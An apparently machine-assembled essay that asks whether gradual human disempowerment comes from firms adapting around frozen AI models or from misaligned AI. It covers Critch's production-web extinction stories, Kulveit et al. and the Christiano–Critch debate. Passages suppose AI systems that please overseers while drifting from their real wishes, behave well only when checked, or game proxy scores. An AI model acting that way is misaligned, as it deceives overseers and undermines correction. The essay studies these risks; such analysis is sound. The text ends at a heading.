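# Does the Catastrophic Risk of AI Lie in the Firms That Adapt Around It or in the AI Systems Themselves?

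## Frozen models, firms and gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is a slow and lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work and decisions from people. It would happen in small steps, many of them legal and profitable, whereas in the better-known picture of AI catastrophe, a powerful system escapes control and seizes power more or less at once.

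People who take catastrophic risk from AI seriously disagree about where it comes from. Some point to firms, which they expect to reorganize around AI to keep up with competitors and, over the years, leave people with less to do and decide. On this view, the remedy lies mainly in how societies govern companies and markets. Others reply that the outcome still depends on AI systems that do not do what people want, or that a handful of people are more likely to end up in charge of everyone else. The first view starts from the fact that most AI now in commercial use does not learn from the work it does.

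### What stays fixed after release

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of these weights whenever the model makes mistakes. In the first stage, the company training the model, called the developer, feeds it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In the second stage, the developer refines the model with smaller sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. Training produces a very long list of numbers such as -0.180 and 0.191. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* points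 out that even a specialist would struggle to work out from such a list what the model was for.

After training, the developer usually freezes the model, which means its weights do not change while it is in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A coding assistant that finished training in January has not been trained on software published in March, and it can repeat a mistake that a user has corrected many times. Developers collect feedback and release improved versions, but each version is a separate product with its own round of tests. When a chatbot recalls a user's name from last week, it has looked the name up in a stored note, and its weights have not changed.

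Developers freeze models for practical reasons. A network that learns something new tends to overwrite what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that this affects large modern models as much as the toy networks of 35 years ago. Every change to the weights also requires training equipment and new safety checks. Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* last December that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Not all models stay frozen, though. Research on continual learning (updating a model's weights after release from what it encounters in use) is active, and Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory already retrains open models on its customers' feedback.

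### How a firm gets more from the same model

A model does very little for a business until someone adds a scaffold, which consists of standing instructions (prompts), tools such as a search engine or access to a customer database, stored notes, and software that controls what happens and when. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components.

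The scaffold can improve while the model's weights stay fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of methods for doing this, uses θ for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. From one round to the next, the weights stay the same, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ, while an improvement step uses the scaffolds so far to produce a new one, Σₜ₊₁. The step may rewrite a prompt, change what the memory keeps and how the system retrieves it, or add a tool. Such changes are fast and easy to undo, and they pose no risk of catastrophic forgetting because they don't alter the weights.

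Definitions of "frozen" vary. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues reserve the word for systems that carry nothing over even from one message to the next. They place systems that adapt within a single conversation one level above that, followed by systems that keep notes between conversations, and then systems whose parameters change. Under the more common definition, a model is frozen if its weights don't change, even if it keeps notes between conversations.

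*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested two frozen models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, as a bank's customer service agent. Another model played the customers. There were 97 cases and about 700 policy documents to search, and nearly every case counted as solved only if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. Each model went through all the cases four times. In the plain version, it kept nothing between rounds. In the version with memory, it was told after each case whether it had succeeded and, if it had failed, which steps would have been right. It then wrote a short rule ("when this happens, do that") into a searchable store.

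Averaged over the four rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 24.8% of cases without memory and 39.7% with it, and Mistral Large solved 6.4% and 17.0%. With memory, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 cases solved in the first round to 48 in the fourth, while without memory it stayed roughly level. Mistral Large still improved, to 10.3%, when it was told only whether it had succeeded.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The models met the same 97 situations every time, though the conversations were worded differently, and Tablan and colleagues did not test unfamiliar kinds of case. The feedback was always correct, which no real service desk can count on. All three researchers also work for the company that makes the memory software. But recurring cases must be a good part of what any service desk handles. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of cases with rules written by Claude Sonnet 5,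 more than with its own, and Claude, the stronger model, gained from Mistral's rules too. This matters for the dispute about firms because what the system learned on the job was not tied to the model that learned it, so a firm that changes its AI supplier could keep it.

Organizational adaptation covers every change a firm makes to get more from AI, whether to its scaffolds or to its jobs, procedures and decision rights (who may decide what). Hindustan Times' *Next AI advantage will be continuous improvement* describes an ordinary case. A retailer's support system treats a claim for a damaged item as a change of mind and applies the wrong refund policy. An employee corrects the error, but weeks later the system repeats it on a nearly identical claim because the correction never reached the system.

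Suppose the retailer's call centre now tries to fix this. In the first month, it adds a rule to the prompt telling the model to ask for a photograph before choosing a refund category. In the third, it sends unclear claims to a person and lets the AI system settle the rest alone. By the sixth, errors are down, the centre has stopped hiring for first-line jobs, and the remaining employees write rules and hear appeals. The model's weights have not changed, so testing it in month one and month six would show no difference, yet software now has the authority to approve refunds that a person used to approve. The centre could delete the photograph rule in a minute, but the other changes would be harder to reverse, since the people who knew how to judge a damaged parcel may have left.

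### The argument of Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, which named the idea, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that enough changes like a call centre settling refunds without people, across enough institutions, could add up to a catastrophe, even though one such change would not be catastrophic. They base this argument on six claims.

1. People live inside large systems, such as economies and governments, that broadly produce what people want. Nothing in the nature of these systems guarantees this.
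2. Two kinds of control keep the systems that way. Explicit control is deliberate: people vote, choose what to buy, strike, boycott. Implicit control comes from dependence. An economy needs workers, a treasury needs people with incomes to tax, and an army needs soldiers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind may well matter more, and that it is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
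3. If AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds weaken. A strike has little force when the employer can do without the strikers.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may chase the rewards more effectively than people did. Online platforms have already tuned their content to be addictive, and better tools could take the tuning further.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. The tobacco industry spent decades turning its money into influence over both government policy and public attitudes.
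6. If several of the systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, in the worst case unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

For the economy, the second claim rests on two US figures. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for labour about 60%, a share that has stayed steady for over a century. The two overlap because one divides GDP by who spends it and the other by who earns it. Most consumers can buy things because they earn wages. If firms no longer need to pay people to work, and governments do not redistribute the proceeds on an unprecedented scale, households lose their wages and, with them, their influence as customers.

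The figures show that the American economy depends on people today, but not that it serves people because of this dependence. A sceptic could even take the century of stability as evidence that labour will keep its share under AI, since it did so through one new technology after another. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to move into harder work, whereas AI may come to do nearly all mental work better than people, including whatever new work appears. That may be right, but it is a forecast about AI that statistics from the past hundred years cannot confirm.

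For states, the evidence is a comparison with countries that depend on oil revenue. Political scientists have long argued that such governments listen to their citizens less because they need their taxes less. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit applies this argument to AI, saying that states are less likely to be democratic if they do not need their citizens to pay taxes or fight. The comparison is only suggestive. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. On the other hand, even the harshest oil states have been limited by their need for human police and soldiers, and automated security forces would remove that limit.

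Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, so the economy looks healthy by every usual measure. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, an obvious remedy for relative disempowerment, can weaken citizens' influence over the state, because they come to depend on it when it no longer needs them.

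All of this could happen before machines can work without people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots in practice, adds an earlier stage in which workers compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If such teams outcompete unaided workers by being more efficient, and their work reflects their human members' values less faithfully than unaided work would, then human values could lose influence while people still hold the jobs. The call centre in its third month is roughly at this stage.

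Alignment usually means how far an AI system does what the people it serves want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the term to societies, calling an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. The refund system may do exactly what the retailer wants, and every other firm's system may do the same for its owner, while the economy as a whole drifts away from what most people want. Kulveit and colleagues state that this can happen even if each AI system successfully follows its local instructions. Calling an AI "aligned" or "misaligned" is therefore ambiguous without specifying with whom. Bengio and colleagues' definition of misalignment likewise allows the intentions at stake to be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. They also list a "passive" loss of control, in which broad adoption of AI undermines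 human control because people rely on it too much for important decisions.

### Three things "the risk lies in firms" can mean

Kulveit and colleagues argue that individuals and institutions following their own incentives are enough to cause gradual disempowerment, without any plot by AI systems. In their account, firms would loosen human oversight because those that kept it strict would fall behind. Concluding from this that the risk lies in firms could mean at least three things. It may mean that firms cause the disempowerment, so people would keep their influence if firms did not compete and reorganize as they do. It may mean that firms deserve the blame and ought to pay for the damage. Or it may mean that intervention works best on firms, so legislators would do more good by spending their time there than on AI models, taxes or elections.

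Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, gives an example in which the trigger of a harm, the responsibility for it and the best place to prevent it can lie with different parties. A developer trains a model and takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company adapts the model for the insurance trade. An insurance agent then uses the tool over time and unintentionally changes it so that it discriminates illegally against clients. (Wilf-Townsend imagines the agent's use altering the weights, but a store of bad notes around a frozen model could presumably have a similar effect.) The agent triggered the harm, but responsibility is much less clear. The agent did not intend the harm and was poorly placed to notice it, while the software company chose to bring a general tool into a trade with its own risks. The best place to prevent the harm may be the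 developer, who did nothing wrong but knows most about how to test for it. Each sense of "the risk lies in firms" can therefore point to a different firm, sometimes a developer and sometimes a deployer, which is the EU law term for an organization that uses an AI system in its own work.

The same gaps appear at the scale of a whole economy. Competition might cause people to lose influence without any single firm deserving much blame, if a firm that held out against AI would lose its customers to one that did not. Even if firms are a cause, that does not settle what the remedies should be. Kulveit and colleagues also count rival states and individuals who prefer what AI offers among the causes, and their proposals are just as broad. They want indicators of how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenues, and faster and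 more representative democratic processes. Much of that is work for governments. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, would put some of the burden on companies. She told CBS News that both developers and deployers could build in fixed points at which a person has to stay involved. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value such a rule sacrifices, the more a firm stands to gain by getting around it.

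## The case for placing the risk in firms and markets

A firm that respects a costly limit on AI while its rivals get around it will probably lose business to them. The argument that the risk lies in firms and markets starts from this problem. In its strongest form, it combines claims from several writers:

1. The models that firms use are frozen, so whatever changes from month to month, it is not the weights.
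2. Something adapts all the same, and it is the firm, which rewrites its prompts and rearranges jobs, procedures and decision rights around the model.
3. Firms are under competitive pressure, meaning that a firm loses sales, capital or position if it adopts AI more slowly than its rivals. Adaptations that cut cost and delay therefore spread, and removing people often cuts both.
4. This continues whichever model the firms use and whichever firms are involved. If one retailer or AI supplier drops out, another takes its place and the same adaptations win.
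5. So the cause of gradual disempowerment, and the best place to intervene, is the firm or the market.

Premise 1 may not stay true. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. But the argument could hold even without that premise. If models learned on the job, competition would still favour whatever cut costs, though it would be harder to tell whether a change came from the firm or the model.

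The argument depends more on premise 3. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) partly supports it, arguing that companies discount the risks of AI work they cannot check because the harm comes late, is spread thinly and falls first on customers or partners. But the paper also predicts that companies that invest in checking will do best in the long run, so competition might eventually reward oversight.

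Popular versions of the argument predate today's AI products. Common Dreams (2017) responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that turns the earth into a paperclip factory by arguing that humans had already built such a force, the corporation. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* describes a future with companies run by algorithms and "controlled by nobody but themselves". The AI researcher Andrew Critch summarizes it as being about a self-contained network of such companies that gradually stops taking account of human values. Critch's own account also places much of the danger in the dealings between companies.

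### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about a "production web", a group of automated companies that trade with one another until they need nothing from people. The story begins when technology companies sell software that reads a business's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff directly, so they automate most of their own jobs. Companies that do not use the software fall behind, and nearly every industry adopts it.

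The most automated companies close deals fastest. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly among themselves and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One of these companies develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the workers at these companies, who leave with generous retirement packages.

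Goods become very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Nobody can make a legal case against the companies, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep producing until they have used up or ruined the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

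Critch then varies the story three times, and people die out in all four versions. In the second, engineers first automate their own jobs with coding software, and the management software comes later. In the third, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or become less important. A shutdown would now mean civil war with the companies and the people who depend on them, so it never happens. In the fourth version, which unfolds much faster, software organizations that bargain over the internet take the place of the companies.

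The variants are meant to show that the ending does not depend on who does what. Comparing the first two suggests that it does not matter whether management or engineering jobs disappear first, as long as both eventually do. Comparing the first and third suggests that it also does not matter whether companies bypass the banks or the banks automate, because either way people stop handling the money. A law that protected managers' jobs or modernized the banks would change the course of the story but not its ending.

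Since Critch wrote the endings, the variants cannot prove this. They are persuasive only to the extent that each step seems likely. A commenter under Critch's post, who has everyone they mentor study it, objects that the stories assume much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, whereas large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against automation. The commenter thinks more work on the stories could deal with most of this.

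A different limitation matters more for premise 4. In every version, the companies' real objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters and turn out to be incompatible with human survival. Critch varies which jobs are automated first, what the banks do and how fast events unfold, but never whether the AI systems are aligned. Someone who blames misaligned AI could therefore accept all four versions, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected along these lines. A later retelling in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) partly answers this objection. In it, the software learns its objectives, a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, by imitating human business leaders. That is closer to a world in which AI systems do what managers always did, but with no people left in the loop whose needs the companies have to meet.

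### The walk to the restaurant

Critch describes competitive pressure to produce as a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues whichever people, firms or AI systems carry out its steps. An everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is at the front chooses the route, and anyone can be at the front. Critch adds that if you want to stop one person from going to the restaurant, it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

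A robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from its course. In the walking group, the straggler hurries to catch up. In a market, slow producers lose out to fast ones, which pushes the economy back towards faster production whenever a firm strays from it. Critch concludes that someone who finds the loop can predict that machines will replace people, even without knowing which jobs will go first, and can look for ways to weaken the loop.

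The comparison is helpful, but it makes reform look easier than it is. The friends all want dinner, and one conversation can change where they have it. Competing firms have no shared goal and no comparable conversation, and if most of them agreed to slow down, each could gain by breaking the agreement. Because persuading a whole industry is very hard, people who make this argument tend to call for laws.

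Keeping a person in the process may not weaken the loop either. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each promise to answer any attack with annihilation. In one version, a detection system retaliates automatically. In the other, officers monitor the system and are under public orders to retaliate if it detects an attack. A false alarm starts the war in both versions, because the officers are ordered to do what the machine would do automatically. A clerk who has to approve 500 refunds an hour that an AI has already decided would be in a similar position.

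Critch's argument still allows that AI systems can be harmful. In the agent-focused description of the production web, many agents together destroy humanity, each playing a significant part but none being the main cause. In the agent-agnostic description, competitive pressure produces processes that take control away from people and then drive them extinct. Critch says the two descriptions are compatible, just as chemistry and biology are compatible accounts of the human body. One possible remedy, based on the first description, is to give every agent a strong preference against marginalizing people. Another, based on the second, is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for firms to interact. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary, but admits that nobody has yet worked out what level of competitive pressure is tolerable.

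This leaves the argument weaker than its popular versions. If both descriptions are true, premises 1 to 4 could all hold and aligning AI systems could still be a good intervention. Critch's account still supports the claim that fixing one AI system or one company at a time may not be enough.

Critch and Russell divide the process into four steps. First, AI spreads while it is helping its users. Second, institutions gradually hand over control to it, because automation makes them faster and fast companies prefer to deal with other fast companies. Third, people fail to agree on when to slow down. Fourth, once the companies can supply one another, they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. The preference for fast partners adds to premise 3, because a company that keeps people in charge could lose suppliers as well as customers.

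Critch and Russell's real-world example of harm without a culprit is the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. An audit of any one trading firm might have found nothing wrong, and Critch and Russell conclude that auditing individual companies won't suffice. They want one or more institutions to monitor how automated systems interact worldwide and to check whether people can still shut them down or redirect them. A crash that lasted minutes is weak evidence for a loss of control that would take decades, but it does show that harm can result from the interaction between firms rather than from any one of them.

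### Four reasons to replace people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues list four incentives for using AI in place of human workers, and only one of them depends on rivals.

The incentive in premise 3 is competitive pressure, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to affect decisions about investment, supply chains and resource use.

Software is easier to scale than a human workforce. A refund clerk takes months to train, and a surgeon takes many years. Once an AI system can do a job, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, and can switch most of them off when demand falls, such as after the Christmas returns.

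Governance gaps arise because lawmakers have had a century or more to regulate employment but very little time to regulate AI. An employer who hires a person takes on duties about pay, hours, safety and dismissal, and usually owes payroll taxes. Few of these obligations apply when an AI system does the same work, so the rules that protect workers also raise the relative cost of employing them.

Anticipatory disinvestment means people stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to make those skills worthless. For example, a student might decide against training as a translator, or an employer might cancel an apprenticeship scheme. Workers then end up less capable than they would have been, so AI looks better by comparison even if it has improved less than people expected.

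Even a monopoly would find copying software cheaper than adding staff, with fewer legal duties. Anticipatory disinvestment happens largely outside firms, in the choices of students, parents and governments. Premise 3 therefore leaves out part of the pressure to remove people. This extra pressure strengthens the prediction of disempowerment but weakens premise 5, because a government that reduced competition would leave three of the four incentives in place. A firm's board or a competition authority can do little about payroll taxes and training budgets.

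### One firm or the market between firms

Premise 5 mentions "the firm or the market", but it matters which. Suppose ten equally large retailers use people to decide unclear refund claims. Nine automate the work and lower their prices, while the tenth has conscientious directors who keep the staff. People now decide at most a tenth of the unclear claims, and that share falls to about a twentieth if half of the tenth retailer's customers leave for cheaper shops. Better corporate governance at the tenth retailer has worked as intended but hardly changed the overall outcome. A rule requiring all ten to keep a person on unclear claims would impose a similar cost on each, so none would lose customers to the others by obeying it.

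If premise 4 is true, "the risk lies in firms" and "the risk lies in the market between firms" are different claims. The first suggests changing boards, charters and internal controls, and the second suggests changing the terms on which all firms compete. The stronger the competition, the less a firm's internal reforms can achieve by themselves.

The distinction between risk in firms and risk in markets matters less when one firm dominates. If one of the ten retailers had 80% of the customers, reforming it would change how most refunds are handled, and it could probably afford the cost. A company that supplies the same refund software to all ten would also be worth reforming.

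Whether competition works this way is an empirical question. Economists have long compared it to natural selection, which needs variation, inheritance, and a tendency for some variants to spread more than others. Firms plausibly have all three, since they organize work differently, copy one another's methods, and attract capital when they are profitable. What an AI system learns can also spread, since the models Tablan and colleagues tested did better with rules written by a different model.

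*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment that creates these conditions deliberately. AI agents answer arithmetic problems in a simulated market. One version of the market rewards accuracy, and another rewards low use of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The agents compete blindly, so they have no opportunity to scheme. A third, neutral version keeps variation and inheritance but rewards nothing, so any change in it comes from the copying process rather than selection.

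Premise 3 needs a similar comparison. Researchers could compare how quickly AI replaces people in making decisions in fiercely competitive industries and in places with little competition, such as protected monopolies or tax offices. If the pace is the same in both, the cause is more likely to be that AI is cheap or that managers like it, and policies aimed at competition would not address the cause.

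Economic theory offers a separate argument for acting on the whole market. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose AI agents can divert resources from useful work to raise a proxy score, a measure that stands in for what the firm wants. More diversion raises the probability of a loss shared across firms. That loss cuts the firms' income but affects the agents' scores less. As the loss becomes more likely, useful work brings a smaller return relative to raising the score, which presumably encourages more diversion. An investor in one firm does not bear all the harm that its agents do to others, so private investors may put more into AI than is good for society. The paper examines whether a government could do better by curbing that investment.

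This supports a market-level remedy, but not the five-premise argument as a whole. The agents in the model are misaligned from the start, so the harm comes from misaligned AI and the market together. The model also treats labour and useful AI services as complements, so firms want fewer workers when they get less useful work from AI, whereas in gradual disempowerment they want fewer workers because AI is so useful.

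Selection may also operate at levels above the market. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that it acts simultaneously on individual agents, teams, organizations and the rules that govern them. In Critch's third story, for example, countries relax their rules to attract automated companies. A country that regulates alone may then be in the same position as the tenth retailer, and the argument for shifting the focus from the firm to the market also supports shifting it from the market to an agreement among states.

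Critch cites policy research which found that standards have sometimes raced to the top or the middle instead of the bottom, and that industries differ. The outcome also depends on what a rule regulates. A country that regulates how refund software is built may drive the builders abroad. If it regulates how shops treat customers within its borders, a foreign shop has to comply or give up those customers.

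### When a firm counts as an agent

The distinction between a firm and a market also affects who can be held responsible for the result. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an influential account of when a group is an agent in its own right. List (2021) explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on those goals in light of how it represents the world. Many firms meet these conditions. A retailer, for example, has sales records and forecasts, has profit targets, and hires, buys and sells to meet them.

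List takes the claim that firms are agents literally because social scientists cannot do without it. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and a profit-maximizing firm may fit that description better than any human being does. List argues that if a theory has to assume something in order to explain behaviour, there is provisional justification for believing in it. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street are not a group agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. Workers on strike are not one either, because they act together but remain separate agents, and the same presumably goes for friends walking to a restaurant.

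Not everyone accepts this. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that when we talk about a group's beliefs, we are indirectly talking about its members' beliefs. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) sets List and Pettit's account against research on how people learned to coordinate their intentions. List replies partly with formal results showing that a group's view on a question can differ from its members' views. Suppose a retailer's three directors agree to replace the refund staff only if the AI system makes fewer errors, costs less and is acceptable to customers.

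| | Fewer errors? | Lower cost? | Customers accept it? | Replace the staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each reason and follows the results, it replaces the staff, even though every director thinks it should not. If it votes directly on the decision, it keeps them. The company's choice depends on its procedure as well as its directors' beliefs, so replacing the directors with better people might not change the outcome. This is the best case for corporate governance as a remedy, because a firm can reform its procedure.

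A market has no comparable procedure. Retailers have targets and forecasts, but the market they compete in has none of its own, and economists explain prices by the choices of buyers and sellers. Critch also declines to treat agent-agnostic processes as agents, because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. By List's conditions, a firm can be an agent, but the competition that premise 4 depends on is not one.

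List also suggests that group agents are a special case of AI that runs on people instead of electronics. If so, Common Dreams' comparison between corporations and runaway AI is more than a figure of speech, and it becomes harder to say whether the risk lies in firms or in AI systems as automation advances. A firm cannot act unless some of its members act, whereas an AI system, once running, may need little or no human input. Each job that a firm automates moves part of its decision-making from people, who could refuse, to software, and if it automated every job, the firm and its AI system would be the same thing.

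List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, holds that to be blamed, an agent must also be able to make moral judgments and be guided by them, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and have a free choice. The standard example of a gap in responsibility is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in 1987 and killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the operating company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm. List argues that treating the company itself as responsible could have closed the gap.

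Competition can excuse a firm because blame requires free choice. A retailer that would go bankrupt if it kept its refund staff has little choice about replacing them. Large companies with loyal customers and comfortable profits have much more choice, which makes blaming them easier to defend but also means that competition explains less of what they do.

Liability contracts may not settle the matter. List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can act as a moral agent or if some arrangement transfers liability for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring AI to be a moral agent is too onerous, and that transfer arrangements plausibly fill the gap in responsibility only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. Those grounds are weak for the retailer that had no real alternative. But on List's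 account, regulators can also share responsibility through what they authorize, and policy makers through the institutions they design. Regulators and policy makers could change the rules for all ten retailers at once.

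## The case for placing the risk in misaligned AI systems

Several alignment researchers argue that competition can disempower humanity only if the AI systems inside firms fail to serve the people they work for. A retailer that has automated every job, for example, still has owners. If its AI systems do what the owners want, the owners should receive the profits and decide how to spend them, however fierce the competition. The researchers made this argument mostly in online comments, first on the production web stories, which Critch posted in March 2021, and again in 2025 in response to the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper.

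Both discussions are about what the participants call single-single alignment, in which one AI system does what one person or organization wants. Alignment in this sense leaves open how systems with different owners treat one another.

### Christiano's questions

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, wrote that the production web is an ordinary alignment failure because the management software was never aligned with the companies and people who used it. Critch asked which decision in the stories showed this, and offered to explain how a well-aligned system could have made the same decision.

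Paul Christiano accepted much of Critch's mechanism, agreeing that an aligned firm would also automate fully, join the trading network and produce about as efficiently as it could. But he argued that this doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. People who trade with one another today are under pressure to produce too, and most of what they make ends up as something somebody wants. Christiano therefore asked at what point an aligned firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests.

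He also asked why an aligned automated chief executive would leave the board guessing about whether the company still served people. One that cared about the board's interests could explain the situation, and would want human help in avoiding a catastrophe. When food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to get electricity for the factories.

Christiano could think of two explanations. Perhaps the aligned chief executives handed control to unaligned successors, in which case the problem is misalignment. Or perhaps any firm that helps people loses to firms that don't. In that case, he asked how helping people would put a firm at a disadvantage, because a firm could gather resources as fast as its rivals and still let its shareholders decide how to use them.

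Christiano thinks owners lose little by spending a small part of their income. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of their income, and one owner reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share of it has fallen by about half. If we make the simplest assumption, that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so their share falls by only about a third. On the same assumption, an owner who reinvests only half ends up with about 1% of their original share. Christiano's conclusion therefore depends on people being able to live well on a small part of their income. That is plausible for a large shareholder in a very rich economy, but much less so for a household with few savings and no wages.

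Another commenter doubted that firms serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe, or by ruining a competitor in which they also own shares. An AI system that maximized the share price would be obeying a common instruction but might still harm the people who gave that instruction.

### The skipped check-ins

Critch answered with the story of a company whose automated chief executive starts out well aligned. At first it meets the board regularly for what Critch calls alignment check-ins, and the board's corrections keep its decisions closer to what the board wants. The board then notices that the check-ins slow the company down, and tells the chief executive to act without them more and more often. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to carry on.

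Rival boards are doing the same, and each wishes the others would stop. The boards and their chief executives cannot agree on a halt, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle. He expects companies to bargain more easily over simple goals, such as producing more, than over complicated ones, such as protecting human values. So alignment declines gradually, with each board approving the decline at its own company. By the time water and farmland run short, the machines are no longer well aligned with people, even though no board chose a disobedient system.

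The boards are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each board gets 10 if both companies keep their check-ins. If only one company drops them, its board gets 12 and the other gets 5. If both drop them, each board gets 7, because neither company gains on the other and both make decisions their boards would have vetoed. Each board does better by dropping the check-ins whatever the other does (12 instead of 10, or 7 instead of 5), so both drop them and get 7 instead of the 10 they would have had by keeping them.

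If check-ins were so quick that skipping them gave no advantage, neither board would skip them, and making them that quick is a job for alignment researchers. If the boards could make a binding agreement, they would keep the check-ins even if they were slow. Critch prefers the binding agreement. Rohin Shah, who summarized the production web for an alignment newsletter, concluded that the story depends on both an alignment problem and a coordination problem, and would stop being plausible if either became much less severe. Critch agreed.

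Much of the argument seems to be about where effort would do the most good. Critch thinks an additional researcher should work on bargaining, because trillion-dollar companies already have a strong incentive to make their systems do what they want. Christiano replied that customers may be content with a system that looks good, pleases the board and passes its audits, so commercial pressure could fall well short of producing safe alignment. Critch's own example supports Christiano, since its boards knowingly give up some alignment for speed. But it also shows a limit of alignment research, because a board in a hurry could refuse a better method if it were slower.

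### Yes or no, or a matter of degree

Christiano called the chief executive in this example clearly misaligned. His central examples of what alignment research should prevent include a system that keeps its employer happy with each decision while drifting away from what the employer really wants, and one that behaves well only when someone can check.

Critch objected that Christiano was treating alignment as a yes-or-no property, whereas Critch meant it as a matter of degree. He warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴) rather than 1. A system with a 99.99% chance of getting each decision right would have about a 37% chance of getting 10,000 in a row right.

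The arithmetic matters only if errors are independent and a single one is fatal. A refund centre that gets one claim in 10,000 wrong loses little money. The comparison fits better where a mistake changes the aim of later decisions, for instance when an AI system builds a successor with slightly different goals.

Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but held that the stories are dangerous to the degree that the systems in them are misaligned. If alignment is all or nothing, the explanation can stop at misalignment, because the chief executive doesn't serve the board. If it comes in degrees, we still have to explain why it fell, and in Critch's example it fell because the board ordered the change after hearing a warning. The chief executive did well by the standard of obedience but badly by the standard of the board's lasting interests, so part of the disagreement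 is about which standard should define alignment.

A commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were also imagining different kinds of check-in. Critch's description seems natural if a small team could do a check-in in a couple of days, because the system is then only slightly misaligned to begin with. Christiano's seems better if a check-in would take a large part of the human effort that went into training the system. But even a two-day check-in could be a serious handicap if rival companies decide in seconds.

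### Whether aligned systems could strike the bargain

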